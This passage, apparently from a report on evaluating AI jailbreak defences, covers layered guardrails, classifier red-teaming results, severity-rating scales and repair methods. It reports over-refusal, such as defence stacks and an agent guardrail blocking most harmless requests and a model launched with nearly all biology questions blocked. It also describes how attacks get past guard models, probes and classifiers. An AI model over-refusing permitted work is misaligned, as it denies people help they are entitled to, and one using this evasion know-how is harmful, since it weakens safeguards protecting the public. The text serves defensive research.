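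The automated grader refused to grade 240 of the 8,003 responses, apparently because it was a model trained to avoid harmful content. The refusals were concentrated among successful attacks, and a second grader judged 167 of the 240 responses to be breaches. Counting a grader's refusal as a failed attack would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 points for most defences. The rate for the guard model would not have changed, because it had blocked nearly everything before the grader saw it. One of the researchers labelled 618 responses by hand, mostly ones that were difficult for the grader to judge, and counted more breaches than the automated graders had. Using those labels raised success rates by up to 6 points but did not change the main conclusions.

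As a baseline for interpreting the overlap between defences, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much two runs of the same attack agree when there is no defence. The requests broken in one run correlated with those broken in another at 0.62 on average. No pair of defences exceeded this by more than 0.026, which is well within the noise. The defences tended to fail on the same requests, mostly because some requests were easier to get answered than others. Accounting for these differences in difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation among pairs that didn't include the guard model.

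The prompt-level test showed that the mechanisms mattered so little because four of the seven defences almost always let the model's own answer through on the 800 shared attack prompts. Two of those four blocked nothing, so they always failed on the same prompts. A tester who looked only at that perfect correlation might conclude that the two had the same blind spot. Running the undefended model on the same prompts shows that neither defence was doing anything.

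It also reveals defences that block many prompts but add little protection, as GradSafe did. On Llama-2-7b-chat, a second model that refuses more readily, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts. The pattern of breaches with the probe in place still correlated at 0.965 with the undefended model's, because most of the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway.

### Attacking the assembled stack

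With all seven defences in place on Vicuna, 7 of 300 attacks succeeded, compared with 9 with the guard model alone. Chance could easily explain that difference. To test the other six defences, Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard model and attacked the rest as one system, and 57.3% of attacks succeeded.

Multiplying the six individual success rates would predict a combined rate of about 14%. This would be wrong even if the defences were independent, because each rate was measured with the model behind the defence, so the product counts the model's own refusals six times. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a better estimate, the share of requests that got past all six defences in separate tests. That estimate was 47.3%, still ten points too low.

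They attribute the gap to interactions between the defences, but luck in the search may explain much of it. With a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, the earlier formula implies that two runs against the bare model would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. The likelihood filter and the token-anomaly statistic show a similar gap. The success rate predicted from separate tests was 65%, and the rate measured with both in place was 72%, although neither defence blocked more than a handful of these prompts. An estimate that requires six separate searches to succeed on the same request will be lower still. Whatever the cause, a developer who relied on that estimate would have overestimated the protection.

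False refusals are better evidence of interaction between defences, because harmless prompts don't involve an attacker searching for a way through. When the seven defences were tested separately, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no defence had refused alone. Some defences change the prompt or the system context, so later ones receive different input from what they were tested on. The stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts that look risky. Adding the other six defences to the guard model stopped two more attacks in 300 and raised false refusals on the 100 matched prompts from 26% to 83%.

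The guard model's advantage also depended on the attack. In a second series, another language model read the target's replies and rewrote the request. This attack tried about one thirtieth as many candidates as the genetic search, but it succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the genetic search. It succeeded 22% of the time against the undefended model, so the guard model barely helped. The refusal-priming prompt, which had no effect on the genetic search, reduced this attack's success rate to 7%. Small differences between these rates mean little because they come from separate searches. Still, a developer who had tested with only one kind of attack could have kept the wrong defence.

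Alotaibi and Ahmed tested two small, older models with single-message attacks, so their rates are weak evidence about commercial systems. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger difference between attacks on another pipeline, where standard attacks had a 0% success rate and an attack designed for layered defences had a 71% success rate.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

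Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* included an early experiment that added layers one at a time. The researchers sent a random sample of prompts from a red-teaming programme to four configurations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 16% of the attacks succeeded against a version without safety training and 14% against the safety-trained model. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

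Safety training contributed only two points here, probably in large part because of the choice of prompts. Red-teamers had written them to get past classifiers, often by changing the question until it looked harmless. The altered questions contained fewer signs of harm to trigger a trained refusal, and they often failed to produce the intended information even from the version without safety training. The output classifier's 1.5-point contribution also depends on its position, because it could stop only what the input classifier had missed.

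A second experiment used only jailbreak prompts on chemical weapons questions that had worked on a model without safety training. Of these, 86% succeeded against a newer safety-trained version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and under 5% succeeded once the researchers added improved classifiers. The classifiers appear to lower the success rate by more than 80 percentage points in this experiment and by 13.5 in the other, largely because the attacks were selected differently.

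The prototype classifiers in the red-teaming programme refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a public product. The improved classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. Pairing the prototype's 0.5% jailbreak success rate with the later system's refusal and compute figures would be misleading.

The programme also revealed a wrapper failure. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. In a test of the classifier alone, that answer would have counted as a successful detection.

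### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues compared four classifier systems on robustness, refusals and the amount of computation they use. The oldest pairs an input classifier with an output classifier, and the second is the exchange classifier described earlier. The third uses a small classifier to screen everything and a larger one to examine what the small one flags. The fourth uses a linear probe for the screening.

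| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Rate per million queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with linear probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

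The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, because its linear probe, which needs almost no compute, handles most of the traffic alone. The final system refuses slightly more production queries than the two systems before it.

The gain in robustness is much less certain. A single vulnerability in 198,000 queries is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 28 per million, which is above the oldest system's measured rate. If the oldest and newest systems were equally robust, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the newest about 15% of the time. The red-teamers also faced different Claude models, and the later tests used different questions and rewards. No participant in the bounty programme had found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade that drew fully detailed answers to every target question, but experts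 outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues also used about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers to examine which classifiers work well together. Scores from the linear probe and a small external classifier were less correlated than scores from two external classifiers. Combining the probe with the external classifier also let fewer attacks through than combining the two external ones. A second classifier that makes different mistakes from the first has a lower conditional miss rate, so it can add more than one that performs better alone.

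The recorded attacks did not target this combination, however, and an attacker might find a weakness that the two classifiers share. In the study by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the middle-layer probe caught 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of the prompts optimised against it on Vicuna. Anthropic's linear probe has a different design and reads every layer, following the answer as the model writes it. Live red-teaming of the final system is better evidence of its strength than the recorded exchanges, even though there was only one vulnerability to count.

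### Swapping guardrails on a fixed agent

Another way to compare guardrails is to swap them in an otherwise unchanged system. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, with an agent that carries out household tasks in a simulator, using GPT-4o to plan its actions. They attacked it with 300 unsafe instructions disguised in five ways and counted how often the guardrail never intervened (the bypass rate) and how often the harm occurred in the simulator (the hazard rate).

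Without a guardrail, the hazard rate was 47.74%. Llama Guard, checking the text of the agent's plan, let through 44.42% of the attacks. If those attacks were as dangerous as the rest on average, the hazard rate would fall to 21.2%, close to the measured 21.18%. MADRA, in which several language models debate each instruction, let through 22.08%. The same calculation gives a hazard rate of 10.5%, but the measured rate was 13.41%, so the attacks that MADRA missed may have been more dangerous than average.

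The calculation fails for guardrails that can intervene without preventing the harm. RoboSafe checks each action just before the agent carries it out. Under one attack, its hazard rate was higher than its bypass rate, so some harm must have occurred even though RoboSafe had intervened.

RoboSafe had the lowest average hazard rate, at 5.75%, but it also blocked 91% of safe instructions. The agent completed 11.33% of its safe tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 64.77% without a guardrail, and took more than four times as long. The low hazard rate may therefore be due in large part to indiscriminate blocking.

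A difference in strictness may also explain the study's finding that camera images weaken a guardrail. When Llama Guard received an image along with the agent's plan, its bypass rate rose from 44.42% to 66.11%. The paper suggests that ordinary household scenes dilute the warning signs in the text. But the false positive rate also fell, from 21.67% to 11.71%, as it would with a looser blocking threshold. To separate the two explanations, testers would have to adjust the guardrail to the same false positive rate with and without images, then compare bypass rates.

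## Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Success rates count every breach equally, but a company with ten open jailbreak reports has to decide which to deal with first. Software companies make similar decisions using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each security flaw a score from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks have no agreed equivalent, although several organisations have proposed one.

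### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, after suspending Claude Fable 5 because of US export controls. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The scale covers only cybersecurity, so it would not apply to the hardware chain's poison gas recipe.

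Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes. One is capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if its output is at the level of a domain expert or would greatly speed up an expert's work, and misuse would have severe consequences. The score drops if many of the outputs are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones, because the attacker then still needs the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

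Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works for. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0. If an attack takes several steps, a broader technique is more likely to help with all of them.

Ease of weaponization is how easily an attacker can turn a known technique into a working attack. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article on the proposal, *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, reproduces Anthropic's criteria, which give a low score to a jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries, and a high score to one that works on the first or second try. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the maximum score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

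Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak can therefore be hard to use and still produce output that an experienced hacker would value.

The sum of the four scores determines the initial level, unless capability gain is zero, in which case the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a simple database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

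The exception is necessary because the scores are added. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic in spirit, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. If danger is roughly usefulness times reach, a jailbreak with no usefulness should score zero however far it reaches. But adding a zero leaves the other scores intact, so without the exception a well-known, effortless jailbreak for a tutorial exercise could still score points on the other three axes.

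Reviewers may raise the initial level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The output is serious enough to require a response by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch, so there is no near-term mitigation.
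- The jailbreak combines with other open findings to create a materially worse risk.

Adding the scores also lets a high score on one axis make up for a low score on another. A secret technique that gives experts powerful help could end up at the same level as a public one that helps them only slightly. Once the axis scores are settled, reviewers can raise a level but not lower it, so they could correct an underestimate of the secret technique but not an overestimate of the public one.

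### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell, a flaw in some versions of the Java library Log4j 2, lets attackers run almost any code on an affected system. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, the flaw has a CVSS score of 10, the maximum, and an estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable.

Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find the Log4Shell flaw, either in December 2021 or today. For 2021, it assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw, so the jailbreak gives an attacker something new and gets a more severe rating. Today the flaw is public and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the rating differs because it depends on what other tools can do at the time.

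The CVSS score can stay at 10 because it rates the flaw, whereas the CJS level rates the jailbreak. A company that still runs the old library remains exposed, but an attacker no longer needs a jailbroken model to find the flaw.

The drop to CJS-0 appears to be compatible with the rule against lowering a rating. The rule seems to limit only what reviewers can do within one assessment, since Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time, and a later assessment starts with new scores. Discoverability can also change between assessments. It usually rises, because a confidential technique may become public and rarely becomes secret again afterwards. A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison, as does the constraint on finding flaws.

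Testers can also get a misleading CJS-0 rating by demonstrating a jailbreak on an old flaw. If a technique gets a model to find Log4Shell, the demonstration gives an attacker nothing new, but the same technique might also get the model to find flaws that no scanner detects. Before accepting the rating, reviewers need to know what else the technique can get the model to do, which may take further probes.

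### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. The framework covers only cybersecurity and has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains what scores of 0 and 3 mean for each component.

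| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on what existing models and tools can do | Attack capabilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort to carry out an automated task |
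| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

Reviewers combine the severity and likelihood scores into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, and Tom's Hardware describes it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. For example, attackers can already pay someone on the black market to knock a website offline with a flood of traffic. A jailbreak that offers the same service has no capability gain, but one that produces a better attack than those on sale can score higher.

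According to the Forum, the developer should still deal with a jailbreak rated zero, but through ordinary measures such as the platform's usage policies and standard cybersecurity ratings.

Tom's Hardware calls the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic helped found the Forum, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that the company helped write the new document.

The two scales set different standards for the top capability-gain score. Anthropic compares the output with the work of a human expert, while the Forum compares it with what the same model could do without safeguards. On these descriptions, a jailbreak that removes every safeguard from a model only slightly better than existing tools could score 3 on the Forum's scale but low on Anthropic's. The Forum's standard measures more directly how badly the safeguards failed. To apply it, however, reviewers need a version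 of the model without safeguards, which usually only the developer has.

The framework is not ready for use. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test version 1.0 against different jailbreaks and accept public comments until 21 December 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. A useful test would be to have separate teams score the same jailbreaks, since a shared scale helps little if the teams assign different severity levels.

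### 0DIN's formula

0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, uses a scale that depends less on reviewers' judgement. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* calculates a score from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD).

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. RT, for retargetability, is the share of tested subjects on which the technique works. FD, for fidelity, is the average quality of the output, from 0 to 1.

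In 0DIN's worked example, a technique affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects, and produces output with an average quality of 80%. Vendors contribute 1.5 points to the score, models 1.05, subjects 2 and output quality 2.4, for a total of 6.95.

The score depends on how many models the testers try, which 0DIN now caps at 31. If the technique in the example still affected only seven models but the testers tried 31, its score would fall to about 6.2, although it would be just as dangerous to anyone using those seven.

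The formula also limits the score of a jailbreak that works on only one model. With five vendors and 31 models, such a technique would score about 6.5 even if it succeeded on every subject with perfect output. On Anthropic's scale, an equally versatile cyber jailbreak could be critical if that model were far ahead of all other tools, because the scale measures breadth by tasks and targets, regardless of how many models the technique affects.

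JEF's formula doesn't account for whether an attacker could already find the information elsewhere. A technique that worked on every model and subject with perfect output would score 10 even if all the information were in public libraries. 0DIN says the score reflects how dangerous the output is, but fidelity measures only the output's detail, correctness and plausibility. The test subjects include both chemical weapons and copyrighted text, and the formula weights them equally.

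0DIN's use of the score helps explain these features. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) says the score standardises how the company sorts and discloses reported vulnerabilities. Someone who coordinates disclosure across the industry needs to know how many vendors to warn, while an estimate of capability gain is more useful to a developer deciding whether to interrupt work to fix a fault in its own model.

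### What the ratings leave out

None of these scales identifies the component that failed. Two jailbreaks that are equally easy to use and give attackers the same help get the same rating, even if one comes from a careless sentence in a system prompt and the other from a weakness in the model's training. Deleting the sentence takes minutes, but fixing the weakness may take months. Anthropic's scale reflects this difference only by allowing a higher level when no near-term mitigation exists.

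To use that option, reviewers first need to trace the breach, because they cannot estimate the repair time until they know what needs repairing. They can set the initial level immediately and raise it later if necessary. The raised level combines the harm an attacker could do with the time a repair would take. Someone who sees only "CJS-3" cannot tell which of the two explains the rating, so a report should also give the four scores and the reason for any increase.

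A rating of the technique also leaves out the application around the model. Resilient Cyber says the same jailbreak could produce an embarrassing transcript in a customer service chatbot and a serious outage where a model can act on a company's production systems by itself. Kumari reports that Microsoft similarly judges severity by consequences such as unauthorised access. The developer cannot know what every customer has connected to the model, so each customer would have to adjust the rating for its own application. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most organisations never made the equivalent adjustment to CVSS scores.

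*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from the American think tank CNAS, covers part of this gap. It recommends rating jailbreaks on universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks are the dangerous capabilities that the jailbreak releases, and diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce it. Depth, which has no direct counterpart in the other scales, is whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out as an agent. A depth rating would show that a technique can take over an agent, but not what that agent could damage.

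The axes also don't record whether attackers are already using the technique, although AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. For ordinary software flaws, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability of exploitation within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, using EPSS can give an organisation the same risk coverage as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the repair work. An equivalent for jailbreaks would need data on real attacks, much of which is in developers' private logs.

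The scales also count only what attackers gain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says firms must also weigh how much their models help defenders. A high rating is a reason to act quickly, but it does not show that blocking a whole class of requests would do more good than harm.

### The argument over a shared scale

Developers and governments need a shared scale so that they mean the same thing by "severe". CNAS notes that the severity of the Fable 5 jailbreak was still unresolved when the government acted. Developers also cannot treat every finding as an emergency, because automated searches can find hundreds of working variants. Resilient Cyber compares jailbreak ratings today with software security before CVSS, when incompatible ratings wasted effort and led to inconsistent priorities. It warns that the same could happen if every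 developer and regulator invents its own scale.

Organisations can also misuse a common score, as the history of CVSS shows. For years, the US government set repair deadlines mainly by CVSS scores, which did not show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or could reach the affected system. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those mandates with a decision framework that considers more context. This experience is a good reason not to set deadlines by severity alone, but it does not undermine the case for a common vocabulary.

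A more serious objection is that developers would score their own failures. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as its member firms. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is drafting its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The rule against lowering a CJS level offers limited protection, because it applies only after someone has scored the four axes. A developer that wanted a low rating could argue that existing tools already do what the jailbroken model does, and a capability gain of zero would end the scoring.

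CNAS would have two government agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and rate its severity. This would take the decision away from the developer, although a government in dispute with a developer is not a neutral judge either. Resilient Cyber favours OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a broader project that Resilient Cyber's author helped found. The project's founding members include people from US agencies and banks, but also from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

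Excluding developers entirely would be hard, because they control the unguarded models and the logs. As a compromise, the developer could run the comparisons and an outside body could check them, starting with the claims of zero capability gain.

The moving baseline would remain a problem even if scoring were independent. In explaining the Forum's zero, Tom's Hardware counts language models with fewer safeguards among an attacker's alternatives. One developer can therefore lower the rating of a jailbreak on a competitor's model by releasing a model with weak safeguards. If several developers release models that will all help with the same attack, each can claim that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing because the others are available. Ratings would then fall even though attackers had more help than before.

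The moving baseline is still useful for deciding which report to handle first. Blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere does little to stop them and can inconvenience legitimate users. But falling ratings do not show that the public is safer. To track public safety, reviewers could also score each jailbreak against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a date several years earlier. Log4Shell would keep its 2021 rating on that measure.

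## Choosing the repair

A team can use the severity rating to decide how soon to act and the attribution to decide what to repair, but the failed component may belong to someone else. The hardware chain can rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon, but only the developer can retrain the model the chain rents. Few developers publish how long their repairs take, so most of the times below are rough estimates.

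| Finding | Possible repair | Who can make it | Time | Main cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model failure | Further safety training, including adversarial training | Developer | Weeks or more | More refusals of harmless requests |
| Model failure | Removing dangerous material from the training data | Developer, for a new model | Months | Loss of knowledge that legitimate users need |
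| Model failure | Withholding or staging a release | Developer | Immediate | Delay for every user |
| Model failure | Model swap | Developer, host or deployer | Hours to weeks | Different weaknesses, and guardrails that need retuning |
| Guardrail failure | New training examples | Whoever runs the guardrail | Under a day to several weeks | Possible new false positives on the same subject |
| Guardrail failure | Moved threshold | Whoever runs the guardrail | Hours, with testing | Fewer misses but more false positives, or the reverse |
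| Guardrail failure | Another screening point | Whoever runs the guardrail | Days to weeks | More computing and sometimes slower answers |
| Wrapper failure | Corrected system prompt | Deployer | Minutes to hours | Changes in unrelated behaviour |
| Wrapper failure | Message validation or tighter tool permissions | Deployer or host | Hours to weeks | Some legitimate messages and actions blocked or delayed |
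| Wrapper failure | User verification | Deployer or developer | Weeks | Loss of privacy, and exclusion of users without proof |
| Joint failure | A change to whichever component restores the match | The owners together | Depends on the component | Coordination between companies |
| Specification gap | Assigning the constraint to a component, then building the safeguard | Owner of the safeguard plan | Hours to decide, longer to build | Depends on the component |
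| Grading error | Correcting the grader and leaving the system alone | Testers | Hours to days | Regrading of earlier results |

A business that runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own servers can make the developer's repairs itself, and may need to. ITPro's *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show 'profound susceptibility'* reports that Cisco's researchers link the weak results of Meta's Llama models to Meta's decision to let businesses that use them tailor the safety mechanisms. Zico Kolter of Gray Swan, quoted by iAfrica, says such a business wants a model with reasonable alignment built in by default.

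### Training the model to resist attacks

The most direct way to repair a model failure is to train the model further on the successful jailbreak paired with a refusal. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can keep patching weaknesses this way, but the model may become so cautious that it refuses legitimate requests such as medical questions. The method also covers only attacks already found.

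Adversarial training searches for new attacks as part of the training. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use a version that works on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts text:

1. Take a harmful request and the harmful answer that the model should not give.
2. Keep the model's weights fixed and search for a change to the request's embeddings that makes the harmful answer more likely.
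3. Keep that change fixed and adjust the weights so that the harmful answer becomes less likely and a refusal more likely.
4. Penalise any drift from the original model's behaviour on ordinary conversations, then repeat with other requests.

The search and the training push the same quantity in opposite directions:

L = log p(y | x + δ) − log p(r | x + δ),

where x is the request, δ the change to its embeddings, y the harmful answer and r the refusal. The search chooses δ to make L as large as possible, and the training adjusts the weights to make it small.

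This protects the model against variations on the requests in the training set, but the set may cover ordinary language poorly. Hu and colleagues point out that a model can refuse an elaborate, optimised attack and still comply when someone puts the request in the past tense or translates it into a less common language. They therefore start with harmful answers and use a diffusion language model, which can fill in the beginning of a text as well as the end, to write training requests that might have led to each answer. They generated 1,000 requests for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 most effective and ran adversarial training on the resulting 1,600 requests.

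Hu and colleagues report considerably better robustness than earlier methods in tests on models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. They also prove that the average worst-case loss on generated requests differs from that on real ones by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible size of the loss and ε measures how much the generated requests differ from real ones. The guarantee is useful only if ε is small, which is hard to check because nobody has a complete sample of the harmful requests people might make.

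Developers can also train a model on complete attacks written in words. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind generated varied conversations in which an assistant uses tools such as email, then ran automated attacks to find planted instructions that made the model leak private data. The team paired each successful attack with a response that ignored the planted instructions and completed the user's task. Training on refusals might have taught the model to stop working whenever it met an attack. The team used different tools for training and testing, to check that the model had not just learned to protect particular tools.

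Some defences generalise well beyond their training examples. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) selects a small number of a model's attention heads, which control how it combines information from different parts of a text, and learns how strongly each should act. After training on plain harmful requests and no jailbreaks, the defence rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Training on three families of harmful examples gave almost the same result, 96.58%. The model may already detect harmful content in many disguises, in which case training only needs to connect that detection to a refusal. Both versions had an over-refusal rate of about 10%, and one kind of attack could still succeed much more often than the average.

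The earlier comparison of fixed and adaptive probes showed that a high rejection rate on known attacks is weak evidence that a model would withstand an attacker who adapts to it. Adversarial training will probably stop many variants of known attacks, but it may not stop someone who searches for weaknesses in the retrained model.

Removing dangerous material from the training data takes longer, because the developer has to train a new model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a user can still supply the missing knowledge in the conversation. If no repair is ready in time, the developer can withhold the model or release it in stages, starting with a small group of partners under close monitoring.

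### Retraining a guardrail

Moving the threshold is the quickest way to repair a guardrail, but it works only if the classifier scored the harmful text close to the threshold. Google DeepMind tested a filter that blocks improbable text, with the threshold set to block 1% of harmless material. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two of the three attack methods produced fluent text that did not look improbable, so a stricter threshold would have blocked more harmless material without reliably stopping them.

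A stricter threshold causes fewer refusals of harmless requests when flagged text gets a second check instead of an immediate refusal. Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier in their two-stage system to flag the vast majority of known attacks, although this sent about 10% of all traffic to the second. Users saw a refusal only if the second classifier also flagged the text.

Sometimes the classifier is good enough but is given too little of the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues turned their existing input classifier into the exchange classifier without any special training, by giving it the answer along with the request. Red-teamers found four jailbreaks of the older system that got the model to answer every target question in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. These took an average of 27 hours each to find. Red-teamers found only one such jailbreak of the exchange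 classifier, after 100 hours.

Even a partial repair can make an attack less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. A guardrail that forces attackers to use heavy disguises may therefore leave them with worse answers. However, the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find less damaging disguises.

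If the classifier sees the right text but misjudges it, it needs new training examples. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, retrains a guardrail of 1.7 billion parameters:

1. Staff confirm that the guardrail has missed a new kind of threat, describe it and collect at least 30 examples.
2. Language models expand these into about 4,000 training samples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new disguise, they apply it to both harmful and harmless requests. For a new subject, they write requests that share the subject but differ in what the user wants.
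3. Automated checks send back samples that are malformed or have the wrong label.
4. The current guardrail judges each remaining sample eight times. The system keeps every sample that the guardrail misjudges or is unsure about, along with some that it handles well.
5. The system trains a fresh copy of the base model on the samples kept from this round and all earlier ones.
6. The new guardrail goes live if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Otherwise it gets further training or new data.

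The score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the percentage of requests flagged by the guardrail that are harmful and R is the percentage of harmful requests that it flags. A perfect guardrail scores 100. One round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a less common language, because the models that generate its training samples are weak in such languages.

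Most of each gain came from the round aimed at that threat:

| Threat, in order of training | F1 at the start | F1 just before its own round | F1 just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.68 | 72.68 | 96.65 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.56 | 24.62 | 98.98 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 60.96 | 70.00 | 99.21 |
| Help with gambling | 52.42 | 59.97 | 98.61 |
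| Role-play | 84.13 | 87.33 | 98.44 |
| Mathematical symbols | 57.95 | 68.67 | 97.00 |

Five rounds of training on other threats raised the guardrail's score for mathematical symbols by less than 11 points, while the round that targeted them added 28. The retraining also generalised within the technique: in the same round, the score on a separate test set, built from another research team's version of the mathematical disguise, rose from 77.30 to 92.36. The company that sells the guardrail reported these results using fixed test sets, so they do not show how the guardrail would perform against someone looking for a new way past it.

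*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) also found that guardrails performed poorly on unfamiliar disguises. Llama Guard, a widely used open guardrail, detected 50% of jailbreaks that used one template, 20% of those hidden in code and 12% of those in a simple encoding. The paper proposes a guardrail that retrains itself when it detects input that looks unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested this approach, it never adapted to either of the two misinformation threats, because their wording did not look unusual.

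Training only on the guardrail's mistakes can create new ones. When Ming and colleagues left out the samples the guardrail already handled well, F1 dropped by about nine points for both gambling and role-play. A team that retrains a classifier on one successful jailbreak should also include harmless requests in the same style, as well as ordinary harmful requests, so the classifier does not learn to judge by style alone.

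### Fable 5's biology classifier

Guardrails also need repair when they block too much. Sangfor's original guardrail caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests but blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. Retraining cut the false positive rate to 1.7% and hardly changed detection. The original F1 score of 84 had hidden the problem because about two thirds of the test requests were harmful.

Anthropic faced a similar problem on a larger scale. It launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests suggested the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Blocked questions went to the less capable Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the model's release by weeks or months while the company refined the classifier. The broad block let people use Fable 5 for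 other subjects sooner, but many users with harmless health questions got answers from the weaker model.

To repair the classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, described harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then built new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. The repair took several weeks, far longer than one of Sangfor's rounds, probably in part because Anthropic was reconsidering what to allow as well as retraining the classifier.

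In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to Opus 5. That figure counts all diverted requests, not just false positives, and Anthropic gives no figure for harmful requests that the classifier misses. A looser threshold could also have cut diversions by 85%. Anthropic says the classifier now distinguishes harmless from dual-use questions better, which outsiders could verify if they knew the miss rates before and after the change.

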